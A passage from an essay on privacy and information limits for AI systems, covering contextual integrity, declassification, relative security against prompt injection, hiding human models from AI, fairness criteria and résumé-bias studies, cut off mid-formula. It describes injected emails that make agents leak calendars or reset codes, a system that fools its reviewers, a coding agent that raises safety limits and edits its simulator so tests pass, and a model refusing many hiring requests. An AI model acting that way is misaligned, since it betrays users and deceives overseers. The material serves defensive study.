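Noninterference needs a list of secrets, and a path-specific objective needs a list of delicate variables, but many facts are secret from some people and not from others. For example, a patient tells her doctor about her panic attacks but keeps them from her employer. An AI assistant that treats the attacks as secret can't tell a clinic why she needs an appointment, while one that treats them as public may tell her manager why she will be away on Tuesday morning.

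On the fifth view, no fixed list can capture what people want here, because the setting and the task also matter.

### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) developed the best-known version of this view to explain what is wrong with public surveillance, which other theories of privacy handled badly. Building on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", she argued that each setting has its own norms about what information people may gather and how they may pass it on.

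*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. By this definition, a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy. People who talk about trading privacy for security or convenience usually assume that privacy means stopping the flow of information, so they see a conflict in almost every useful exchange.

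A complete norm specifies five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on the flow, such as "with the subject's consent", "in confidence", "for sale" or "with a warrant".

Describing an information flow without one of its parameters can hide a change. A street camera changes the transmission principle, because someone in the street can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever watches the recording. Defenders who argue that any passer-by could see the same people leave out this change.

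Norms can come from law, a profession or custom, and need not be written down. As evidence that people think in these terms, Nissenbaum points out that US privacy rules for health and finance contain all five parameters. In surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, people's judgments depended on all five, and descriptions that left some out could be interpreted in different ways.

To judge a new practice, an evaluator first compares it with the existing norms. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*, a guide to the theory, lists three possible results. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it, the evaluator then considers the interests of the people affected, broader ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. At this stage the evaluator presumes in favor of existing norms but can still approve the new practice.

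The purposes of the setting matter most in Nissenbaum's account. Patients who fear that their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their health and other people's and so defeats the purpose of health care. This objection goes beyond weighing an employer's interest in hiring healthy people against the patients' interest in getting jobs. The same reasoning may support reporting an infectious disease to health officials even against the patient's wishes.

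### Booking a medical appointment

Suppose the patient asks her assistant to book a visit to a psychiatrist. The assistant can read her email, calendar and medical records. In each of these flows, the sender is the assistant, acting for her:

| Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Transmission principle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | The patient | Symptoms and medication | In confidence, for treatment | Conforms |
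| Her manager | The patient | The hours she will be away | As notice of an absence | Conforms |
| Her manager | The patient | Symptoms and medication | Without her consent | Breach |
| The clinic | Her brother | A diagnosis he mentioned in an email | Without his consent | Unclear |
| The assistant's developer | The patient | The whole exchange | For training later models | No settled norm |

The first and third rows concern the same facts about the same person, so a filter that only detects medical terms would treat them alike. If the patient asked the assistant to explain her condition to her manager, her consent would change the transmission principle and probably the result. In the fourth row, the person who manages the bookings has little need to know about illness in the family, although patients commonly tell doctors about it.

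The last row needs the full evaluation. The developer gains useful data, and the patient may eventually get a better assistant. But a patient who expects her words to end up in training data may leave out her symptoms and get the wrong appointment. The row also shows why Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped formalize the theory, wanted a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the information. Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can obtain data by taking over the firm that holds it.

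Her manager could also infer more than the messages contain. An absence every Tuesday at ten suggests therapy, even if each message gives only the hours. Nissenbaum describes such inferences as moving up a "data food chain", and the question is whether the norms for the original data also cover what people infer from it. She thinks the theory has an answer for inferences from meaningful facts. Mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates are harder, because they seem to have no meaning by themselves and so fall outside the norms.

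### Disputed and unjust norms

This view assumes that there are norms to find. *Say Something Else* (2026), a paper on privacy in language-model agents, notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy. It concludes that an agent can't rely on fixed filtering rules alone, or expect users to list every sensitive detail in advance. Developers have tended to fix the norms anyway, and *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticizes them for taking norms from legal codes, crowdsourced answers or their own judgment. Laws don't always match the norms people live by, and a poll of individual preferences may miss the collective side of privacy.

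The legal scholar Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, imagines a neutral judge applying the theory to a dispute between a consumer and a company that collects data. The two sides will describe the setting differently. Nissenbaum compared searching the web with doing research in a library, where reading records are confidential. Google could reply that its users are customers, or an audience for its advertisers. The library comparison can also help Google. Diamantis had to hand over a driver's license to get a library card, so Google might likewise be entitled to demand identification before each search.

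The judge must then weigh values such as freedom, efficiency and security, with no ranking among them. Diamantis cites several critics, including Prégent (2025) in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, who argue that the theory is too ambiguous to give determinate results. Diamantis adds that ambiguity favors whichever side can afford better lawyers.

Norms also change, and a company can help change them by moving in small steps. No single step departs far from the norm, and each new practice becomes the standard for judging the next. A company that loses in court can adjust the practice and try again, an option that consumers don't have when they lose, and people gradually get used to the practice. Nissenbaum wrote in 2010 that her theory seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", though she hoped that social settings would be robust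 enough to resist them.

She also accepts that existing norms may serve the powerful. She replies that evaluating interests, values and purposes is as likely as any other method to expose an unjust convention. That seems right when an evaluation takes place, but under the procedure in the glossary, a flow that conforms to an unjust norm is never evaluated. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel raises this problem for technologies that reinforce existing injustices without breaching any norm. He also argues that the theory's conservatism may be a problem when a technology raises new kinds of moral issue.

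Nissenbaum's later account helps with the second problem, because it allows an evaluator to assess a practice without comparing it with an older one. It could help with the first too, if evaluators also examined flows that conform. Engineers have rarely made such evaluations. Diamantis cites a survey, co-written by Nissenbaum, of computer science papers on contextual integrity, which found that none of them based its technical work on the theory's evaluative part.

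Diamantis doesn't claim that any rival theory is better, and suggests that defenders could reduce the ambiguity by always describing the setting from one party's point of view, such as the data subject's. The data subject's point of view is a natural choice for a personal assistant, at least when the information is about its user, but it wouldn't settle the case of the brother's diagnosis.

### Declassification

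Kozyri and colleagues suggest that contextual integrity can be interpreted as an information-flow property, like noninterference. This requires turning the norms into exact conditions on what a system does. Security researchers had already faced a version of this problem with declassification, the stated exceptions to noninterference. For example, an exception might let a payroll program publish the average of a set of secret salaries. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the policies for such releases by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

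One answer to "what" is delimited release, which generalizes the exception for the password checker. Let E(s, u) be the information that the policy releases, where s is the secret and u is everything else. A program f satisfies the policy if, for all s, s′ and u,

E(s, u) = E(s′, u) implies f(s, u) = f(s′, u).

If E is the average salary, two sets of salaries with the same average must produce the same output, so the program can't also print one person's pay. However, the definition ignores how hard it is to work backwards from E. Suppose the policy allows a program to release a password's hash, a scrambled version of the password, and no two passwords have the same hash. A program that prints the password itself then satisfies the policy, because equal hashes always come from the same password and so produce the same output.

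A policy that restricts only one aspect of a release, such as the amount of information, can leave another open to attack. Suppose a shop may log four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase. If the policy doesn't restrict who chooses the digits, an attacker can choose different ones each time and get all 16 in four purchases. Robust declassification addresses who controls a release by requiring that an attacker who interferes with the system learn no more than one who only watches.

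Policies about "where" can require secrets to pass through a designated part of the system before they become public. Policies about "when" can make a release wait for an event, such as payment for the information.

These questions overlap substantially with Nissenbaum's parameters. For the appointment, the policy might allow the assistant to release the patient's symptoms (what), on her instruction and not the clinic's (who), through the booking form only (where), after she has chosen a clinic (when). The message to her manager needs another policy, because there the assistant may release only the hours. If she asks it the next day to dispute a bill with her insurer, that task needs a third. This is a serious drawback for a general-purpose assistant, because someone has to write each policy correctly before the assistant starts the task.

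### Relative security

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, avoids writing these policies by letting the task determine what an agent may disclose. The threat is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email or web page that it was only supposed to read. Dongol considers agents that fix a plan from the user's request before reading anything untrusted. A trusted program carries out the plan, a language model does steps such as summarizing, and a monitor allows or denies each tool call.

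Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Roughly, let A(s, e) be what an attacker sees from the real agent when the user's secret is s and the attacker's email is e, and let R(s, e) be the same for the reference. The agent is relatively secure if, for any two secrets s and s′,

A(s, e) ≠ A(s′, e) for some email e implies R(s, e′) ≠ R(s′, e′) for some email e′.

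In other words, if an attacker can tell two secrets apart by using an injection, the attacker must also be able to tell them apart by using some email without one. The idea comes from work on processors that run instructions early, based on a guess. Researchers compared the leaks from these processors with those from a processor that runs every instruction in order.

One of Dongol's examples is a calendar assistant that sends Alice's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails "send your calendar" without asking for a meeting, and the assistant obeys. The assistant violates noninterference even without an attack, because its replies depend on the calendar. But the disclosure is acceptable under relative security, because the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting.

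Now suppose the assistant also has access to a private reset code, and it includes the code because the email tells it to. No email makes the reference agent send the code, so this assistant isn't relatively secure.

The first verdict may look odd under contextual integrity. Alice agreed to share her calendar with people who want a meeting, and this sender didn't ask for one, so the flow breaches her transmission principle. Relative security doesn't account for the breach because it compares what an attacker could find out and doesn't check whether each message had permission.

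Relative security can also accept much worse disclosures. Suppose the plan is to read one guess at a password and reply whether it is right, but an injection makes the agent send the whole password. The agent is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have told any two passwords apart by guessing one of them. Dongol therefore defines a stricter, uniform version, in which the choice of e′ may depend on the attacker's original email but not on the secrets. The uniform version rejects this agent because no single guess can distinguish every pair of passwords.

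### The fence theorem

Dongol's main positive result, the fence theorem, applies to agents whose monitor responds to the first read of untrusted content by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could call. Any such agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the real agent tries an injected call, the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent can wait during that step, and every other step is the same for both. The same argument proves the uniform version. Dongol wrote the proofs with help from Claude, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them.

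To keep an injection from leaking private data, an agent has to lose the ability to send messages no later than its first untrusted read. If it reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses that ability, an injection in the email can make it send the secret first. Withdrawing the messaging tool between the email and the secret is still too late if the agent's memory already contains private data.

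An agent that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. Under a second theorem, the monitor can restore them at the start of a fresh session, after the model has lost all the untrusted text it read before. The theorem also assumes that the model can't go on obeying injections forever.

Both theorems depend on several assumptions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call, and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. A model that looks at a secret, or at the monitor's replies, before deciding whether to obey is not covered.
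- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see denials.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The definition also compares only runs in which the attacker receives equally many messages between reads, so it can miss a secret that an agent reveals by staying silent.
- A fresh session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content. In a 2024 attack called SpAIware, a document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, and the instruction came back in later conversations.

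The framework doesn't cover injections that make an agent do harm without leaking anything, for example by deleting a file. It also doesn't cover an incorrect plan, or a tool whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The largest exclusion is probably agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with.

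#### Agents that refuse everything

The monitor can also stop an agent from doing its job. An assistant that reads a clinic's list of free appointments must then send an email to book one. If injections could use the same email tool, the monitor blocks that tool and the booking fails. Relative security doesn't detect this failure, because the reference agent has the same monitor and fails too. An agent whose monitor denies every call is relatively secure for the same reason. Dongol acknowledges this and says developers must check separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

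Giving an agent fewer tools can make it less secure by this definition. Suppose the plan emails a secret report to the attacker by design, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same report through a web request. The agent is relatively secure, since the reference reveals the report too. If the monitor withdraws the email tool, the reference reveals nothing, and the web request becomes a violation. Sabelfeld and Sands rule out a similar anomaly in declassification with the principle that permitting more releases should never make a secure program insecure.

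Relative security also permits bad plans. If the plan for the appointment sends the patient's symptoms to her manager, the reference agent sends them too, so relative security doesn't rule out the disclosure. Dongol provides a way to examine the plan separately. If the reference agent reveals at most a certain part of the secret, such as the hours of the appointment, a relatively secure agent reveals no more than that. A reviewer can therefore check the plan without considering injections, but still has to decide what the manager should know.

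## The view that hiding information is the wrong remedy

Asking what the manager should know assumes that the way to prevent harm is to restrict a flow of information. Critics doubt that this works. Many of their arguments are against the most ambitious restriction proposed, keeping an AI system so ignorant of people that it can't manipulate them.

### The case for ignorance

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urge researchers to work more on AI designs that avoid human models. A human model, in their sense, is anything a system learns about how people think or what they approve of. Many safety methods depend on human models because human values are hard to write down and easier for a system to learn from people's choices and ratings.

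Their main worry is about checking an AI's work. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and people review its designs for made-up cities before trusting it with the real one. The reviewers want a good design, but they can only tell whether a design looks good. If the system knows what reviewers tend to miss, it can aim for designs that look good but aren't, which it couldn't do if it knew about transit and nothing about reviewers.

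In an invented example, half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so 90% of the designs that pass are good. If the system knows the reviewers well enough to get 80% of its bad designs through, only 53% of the designs that pass are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that a high score is weak evidence of what the student knows.

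Hiding information from the system doesn't completely remove the problem. If engineers keep adjusting the system until its designs pass, they may accidentally end up with a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when the engineers adjust the system, not every time the system searches for a design.

They also worry about bugs. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in a system built to solve puzzles, it will avoid solving puzzles. The same mistake in a system with an accurate model of human values could make it seek out whatever people most want to avoid. Even without a bug, a system that correctly cares about people's values gives other parties something to threaten.

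Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider these arguments decisive, and they list several difficulties themselves. A powerful system that knows nothing about people might prove theorems or design tiny machines, but it isn't obvious how someone would use those abilities to bring about a better future. Most useful tasks also reveal something about people. A transit network is built for human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. Keeping a system ignorant also makes it harder to supervise, because if people monitor and correct its reasoning, it will learn about them from the corrections.

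They concluded that designers should decide early whether to use human models, and should use them either very well or not at all. They thought a system trained in a world generated by a program would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. The leading AI systems are now language models trained on human text, so their developers have already made this choice.

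### Limiting what an agent can work out

Withholding data about people would not be enough, because a capable agent can infer things nobody told it. In principle, an agent with enormous computing power could talk to a programmer for a while, then search through simulations of possible worlds until it found one that contained the programmer. A limit on what the agent knows would therefore have to cover what it infers as well as the data it is given.

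The forum author TsviBT (2016), in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, suggests a way to measure this. Ordinary information theory is no help, because the result of a calculation is already settled by its inputs, so learning the result counts as learning nothing. TsviBT instead imagines a predictor that assigns probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't had time to do. Let K be the list of results it already has. A calculation X with result x is informative about another calculation Y to the extent that

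P(Y | K, X = x) differs from P(Y | K).

The XOR function behaves differently under this definition. Suppose X and Y are two unrelated, difficult calculations that each end in 0 or 1, and Z = X XOR Y. If X and Y were coin flips, learning Y alone would not help predict Z. But a predictor that is given the result of Y can use all its time to work on X, and so make a better guess about Z. In TsviBT's illustration, the probability it assigns to the right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

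A designer could try to use this measure to keep an agent from modeling people. For example, suppose a person in a sealed room reads the agent's plans and approves only those that clearly describe a cure for cancer. H is a calculation that gives the person's response to any plan. Before running any calculation, the agent must get permission from an overseer that is a better predictor than the agent. The overseer allows the calculation only if the result would leave it about as uncertain of H as before. The agent may then add the result to K and use it from then on.

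The argument for safety is that the overseer is a better predictor than the agent, so if the agent could predict the person well enough to manipulate them, the overseer could predict them too. But the overseer has kept its own uncertainty about the person high, so the agent can't predict them that well. The agent can still think about cancer without restriction.

TsviBT mentions this use but doubts that it works. One reason to agree is that the overseer has to count observations as well as calculations. A simple learning program with plenty of data on human behavior could find ways to manipulate people without any single calculation that amounts to a detailed model of a person.

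The overseer's answers also leak information. The agent learns from a refusal that a calculation bears on how the person would respond, and from an approval that it does not. For example, an agent can test whether the person cares about side effects by asking to run a calculation about them and checking whether the overseer refuses.

A result that was harmless when the agent obtained it can become informative later. As K grows, the overseer needs more time to read it. With more time to think, it may find that old results, taken together, reveal a lot about the person, but by then the agent already has them. TsviBT points out that the extra time eventually causes a worse failure. Once the overseer can calculate H for itself, it has no uncertainty about H left to reduce, so every calculation looks uninformative and it approves them all.

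Total uncertainty can also be the wrong thing to protect. Suppose the person says "yes" half the time, and otherwise says "no" and gives one of 1,024 equally likely explanations. The agent starts with 6 bits of uncertainty about the response. If it finds out that the person would reject a certain plan, only the explanation remains unknown, and the uncertainty rises to 10 bits. An overseer that tracks only the total would conclude that the agent knows less, even though it has learned exactly what it needed about that plan.

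These leaks might be fixable, but the design is also too strict, which is harder to fix. A better method for inverting matrices would help with cancer research and also with predicting people, so the overseer may forbid it. More fundamentally, finding a good cure means finding a plan that the person would probably approve, which is information about H. The overseer can't prevent a search for manipulative plans by forbidding any search for plans the person will like, because that would also forbid the search for good plans.

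An agent that knows nothing about people can still harm them. Someone can demolish a house without knowing anything about the family inside. The limit restricts harm that depends on predicting people's responses, but an agent that destroys things in pursuit of another goal doesn't need to predict them.

### Facts that training gives away

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) considers withholding information as a remedy for a narrower problem. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct. The model might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what a person would say, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. Both give the same answers where people judge correctly, so training rewards them equally there, but they differ where people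 are mistaken. If the model knew too little about people to predict what they would say, honest answering might be easier to learn.

Christiano agrees that hiding information would prevent one version of the problem if it left the model with no information about people at all. But the environment can leak such information, because anything people have made carries information about how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. A model can use this to predict people's answers, whereas an honest model may have no use for it. Training could then produce a policy somewhere between predicting people's answers and answering honestly. Christiano thinks moderate leakage might be acceptable but would be uncomfortable relying on that.

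In another version of the problem, the model learns to translate its own picture of the world into the one people have, then answers from the human picture. Hiding data doesn't help, because the training answers contain enough information to reconstruct how people see the world. The developers can't withhold those answers, since the model has to learn from them.

Christiano's broadest concern is relying on a fixed set of hidden facts while the systems that might discover them keep improving. Security engineers have a similar objection to systems that are safe only as long as nobody finds out how they work. They prefer to publish the design and keep only a key secret. Christiano sometimes hopes that the training process can be too complicated for a model to predict, but he would achieve this by including other AI systems in it, so that its complexity can grow with the model's abilities.

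He didn't dismiss hiding information entirely. It defeats his specific arguments for why the problem is hard, and he thought he might return to it if other approaches failed. But at the time, he strongly preferred methods that would work even if the model understood people and its own training well.

A commenter under the post argues that success would be hard to measure. The usual way to remove information from a model is to train it against an adversary that predicts the secret from the model's internal states. Cundy and Ermon's second network did something similar with an assistant's actions, which was possible because the owner's internet address varied. But nobody can train the model many times in worlds where human beings are different and check whether its internal states change.

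A fact with only one possible value is independent of everything else, so its mutual information with the model is always zero. By this measure, a model that encodes every fact about human psychology has no information about it. A designer could get a more sensible figure by considering a range of ways human psychology might have been, as Hobson's secrecy rule does with possible worlds, but the figure would then depend on the range chosen.

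Developers could instead train the adversary to answer questions about people. But the adversary might then learn the answers during its own training, and its success would not show what the model knows. If developers prevent this by giving the adversary little time or computing power, the model could keep its knowledge in a form too scrambled for the adversary to read.

### Judging fairness by outcomes

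In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies, Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues similarly argue that limits on information sometimes hurt the people they are supposed to protect. One of their examples is the risk scores that courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

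In an invented example, equal numbers of women and men have a certain record, 20% of these women and 40% of these men would reoffend, and a court detains people whose risk is above 25%. If the risk score can't use sex, it gives everyone with that record a risk of 30%, and the court detains the women although their real risk is below its limit. Detaining them doesn't serve the limit's purpose. If the score could use sex, the court would release them.

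*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* (Nilforoshan et al., 2022) proves a more general result about causal criteria. For almost every population of applicants, if a policy satisfies one of these criteria, there is another available policy that everyone in a broad class of people would prefer. In university admissions, this class includes everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity, in whatever proportion.

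Under some conditions, counterfactual fairness requires a university to admit applicants by lottery. Under any admission rule, some applicants have the highest chance of admission. The criterion requires that each of them would have had the same chance, on average, as a member of another group. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does, so every alternative version of these applicants must also have the highest chance. So must any real applicant with the same features as one of those versions, along with all of that applicant's alternative versions. If the causal model lets test scores vary enough between versions, this chain eventually reaches every applicant, and the university has to admit them all with equal probability.

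Suppose 50 applicants from each of two groups compete for 50 places at a university. A lottery admits about 25 from each group. The university could instead admit the 25 best-prepared applicants from each group, which gives about the same mix of groups and better-prepared students. Someone who cares only about diversity has no reason to object, and anyone who also cares about preparation will prefer the second method.

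On this view, the university should say what it wants from its admissions, including how much it values diversity, and choose the policy that best achieves it. The criticism is strong against anyone who values a fairness criterion only for its results. But the proof applies only to people who judge a policy by who gets in. An applicant may believe that a university should not consider her race, even if ignoring it leads to a mix of students that everyone likes less. Lawmakers may agree with her, and the EU's highest court took a similar view of sex in insurance pricing.

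Choosing outcomes directly also requires a good measure of them. Courts can measure reoffending only through arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where the police patrol. If officers arrest one group more often for the same behavior, a score that predicts arrests perfectly will still be wrong about crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that this kind of error is a serious problem for their approach.

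### Goals that nobody can write down

Defenders of limits on information can reply that they use them because they couldn't specify the outcome, as with delicate states such as a user's political beliefs. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes the same difficulty with manipulation. People's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, so it is very hard to find a principled line between changing them through good advice and changing them through brainwashing. Telling an AI to produce whatever outcome the user wants doesn't help if the AI can change what the user wants.

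In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information a designer would have to communicate about their goal. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a written goal r̂, which only approximates the designer's true goal r*. Both goals depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. The designer fixes r̂ before the agent learns about the environment. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is then the least number of bits the designer must communicate about r* to convey r̂.

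They compare the agent with two baselines:

- V₀ is the best average value of any policy chosen without knowledge of the goal or the environment. A robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.
- V̄ is the best average value from an agent that knows the environment but maximizes a goal unrelated to the designer's. Such an agent may rearrange the world in ways the designer would hate, so V̄ is usually much lower than V₀. The standard deviation of its results is σ̄.

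The designer picks a safety threshold V† somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and any average value below the threshold counts as a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues proved that avoiding catastrophe requires

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · [V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))],

where b = V̄ + σ̄/2, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a specific outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because any particular safe outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the written goal has to identify many alternatives.

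Suppose V† is 0.5 and b is 0.001. The part in brackets is then about 4 bits, so if p is one in a billion, the designer must communicate at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Nobody could write that by hand, but it would fit on a cheap memory card. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger amounts for an agent that maintains a company's software, on the order of terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. Describing one outcome completely might take terabytes, but picking out some safe outcome takes far less unless safe ones are extremely rare. If one in a thousand is safe, it takes about 10 bits.

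The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about another that is almost identical. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and everything in a group has the same value. Here p is the chance of reaching the easiest group. They argue that p may stay just as small, but their argument assumes that if one outcome in a group is possible, all the others are too. This seems wrong for broad groups. "The power stayed on all day" covers a vast number of possible days, and a utility can usually bring about one of them without being able to choose which. If such groups capture most of what the designer cares about, p is close to 1 and the theorem requires only a few bits.

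The theorem doesn't prove that every written goal leads to disaster, but it does require outcomes to fall into broad groups that are easy to reach and similar in value for a short goal to be safe. In another of the paper's examples, a power grid fails to meet this requirement. The designers reward a coding agent for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent raises the limits, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The power stays on most days, but those days are no longer similar in value, because some of them bring the grid closer to a catastrophic blackout.

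The designers could add a rule against changing the simulator, and Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix any one failure after someone has found it. But there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and there are also too many secrets and delicate variables to list. The theorem covers only goals about outcomes, so it gives no reason to think that a rule about how decisions are made would need less information.

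Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some written goal short enough to send, and some limit on how hard the agent pursues it, that together give a better average value than V₀. The proof requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Developers already impose such limits when they penalize a model for moving far from its original behavior or stop its training early, but the proof doesn't show how strict the limit should be.

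Marklund and colleagues note that both methods can be interpreted as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment. People who want to choose outcomes directly may therefore still need to limit information, although the limit applies to everything rather than to a particular secret. Because this limit also reduces what the agent can achieve, Marklund and colleagues hope that designers can instead use feedback from people to keep correcting the goal while the agent works. The agent would then have to keep learning about people, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

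## Does withholding a fact remove its influence?

A fact withheld from a system may still reach it in another form, as with the proxy that matched its source 90% of the time. Designers who limit statistical or causal influence raise this objection to designers who limit inputs and expect that a system can't use a fact it never receives. Xu and Strohmer give the example of a recruiting model that had learned from mostly male data and favored men. Removing explicit markers of gender didn't fix this, because the model could use related details, such as attendance at a women's college.

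Several studies from 2026 looked for this kind of influence in language models that assess job applicants. They changed details on otherwise identical résumés and compared the models' answers.

### Changing the applicant on a résumé

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve listed the same jobs, schooling and skills, but they differed in the name, title and pronouns at the top, in a clause about affiliations and languages, and in some descriptive wording, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

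The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. The models' estimates therefore depend on something in the changed details, but the main experiment can't show which one because they all changed together.

To separate them, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and also combined male names, titles and pronouns with female-coded wording, and the reverse. In the role of ordinary recruiter, four models changed their salary estimates as follows:

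| Model | Effect of a male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

If an employer deleted names, titles and pronouns, the effect in the first column would disappear, but the effect of wording would probably remain. For Mistral, wording accounts for about two thirds of the gap. This is a rough guide because the researchers didn't test résumés without names. In the senior role, male-coded wording raised the estimate in all four models, but a male name had a clear effect only in Llama.

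The wording effect is harder to interpret than the name effect. A model that values "decisive" above "empathetic" treats a man and a woman the same if they use the same word, so it disadvantages women only if their résumés use "empathetic" more and "decisive" less than men's do. Keita and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped wording, partly from lists written by a language model, and human raters didn't check it. The experiment shows that wording can produce a gender gap, but not how large that gap is among real applicants.

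The results on race, which varied a lot between models, have a similar problem. When the researchers asked four models to name the applicant's group, the models were right at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for the White versions, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Differences between groups may therefore partly reflect how obvious the cues were.

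### Taking the name away

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting a fact removes its influence. They converted 60 American résumés to a standard Japanese format and made 24 versions of each, using twelve male and twelve female first names with the surname Sato. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, a small effect of about 0.22 standard deviations of the difference within pairs.

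The researchers then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. This left a gap of 0.14 points, which was not significantly different from the original gap. They also replaced every name with a placeholder, which reduced the gap almost to zero.

The placeholder was bound to succeed because only the name differed within each pair. Without the name, the two résumés were the same text, and any remaining difference was noise. The researchers conclude that the name was the main channel for gender, but nothing else in their experiment could have produced a gap. They cite another study that found bias in anonymized résumés through details such as hobbies and languages. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the researchers had to leave that model out of this part of the analysis.

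Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found no overall effect of names in an Indian setting. They tested four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, on 210 résumés they had built for 14 jobs. To look for caste bias, they compared surnames common among the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with other surnames. The surnames had no statistically significant association with scores or shortlisting.

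Some individual scores still differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé for an IT job 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is from the protected group, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Functional dependence requires only one case in which the surname changes the answer, so effects that cancel out on average would still count. But a pair picked from many comparisons is weak evidence, because models can also give different answers to identical requests. Scoring the résumé many times under each name would show whether the difference is real.

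Roy and colleagues also tried American names from five racial and ethnic groups. They found 29 significant differences between groups in one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, and none in the other three. They warn that finding no significant difference in a model doesn't mean the model is neutral.

Studies differ in both the direction and the size of the bias they find. Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men, while Hoffstedde and colleagues found one for women. Earlier studies disagree too. In one that both teams cite, models favored Black and female candidates for interviews by up to 12 percentage points. The studies differed in the models, résumés and types of judgment they used. A model's salary estimates might reflect existing pay gaps even if it rates women as better candidates. None of the studies tested that explanation, but their disagreement is a reason not to correct for bias by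 adding a fixed bonus for one group. An advantage of deletion is that it doesn't require knowing the direction of the bias.

Some influences can't be removed by withholding a fact. In the Indian study, Nemotron and DeepSeek compared pairs of résumés and chose the stronger one less than half the time when it came first. One résumé has to come first, so the employer can only try both orders and combine the answers.

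### Removing a trait inside the model

A model may infer an applicant's gender from the rest of a résumé even when the name is removed. Researchers have therefore tried to remove traits like gender from the model's representation, the list of numbers that it computes from an input and uses to produce an answer. Developers need examples labeled with the trait to do this, so they have to collect information that a rule about inputs might require them to avoid.

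One method is to train the model against an adversary. A second network, called a probe, tries to predict the trait from the representation. The model learns to minimize

task error − λ × the probe's error,

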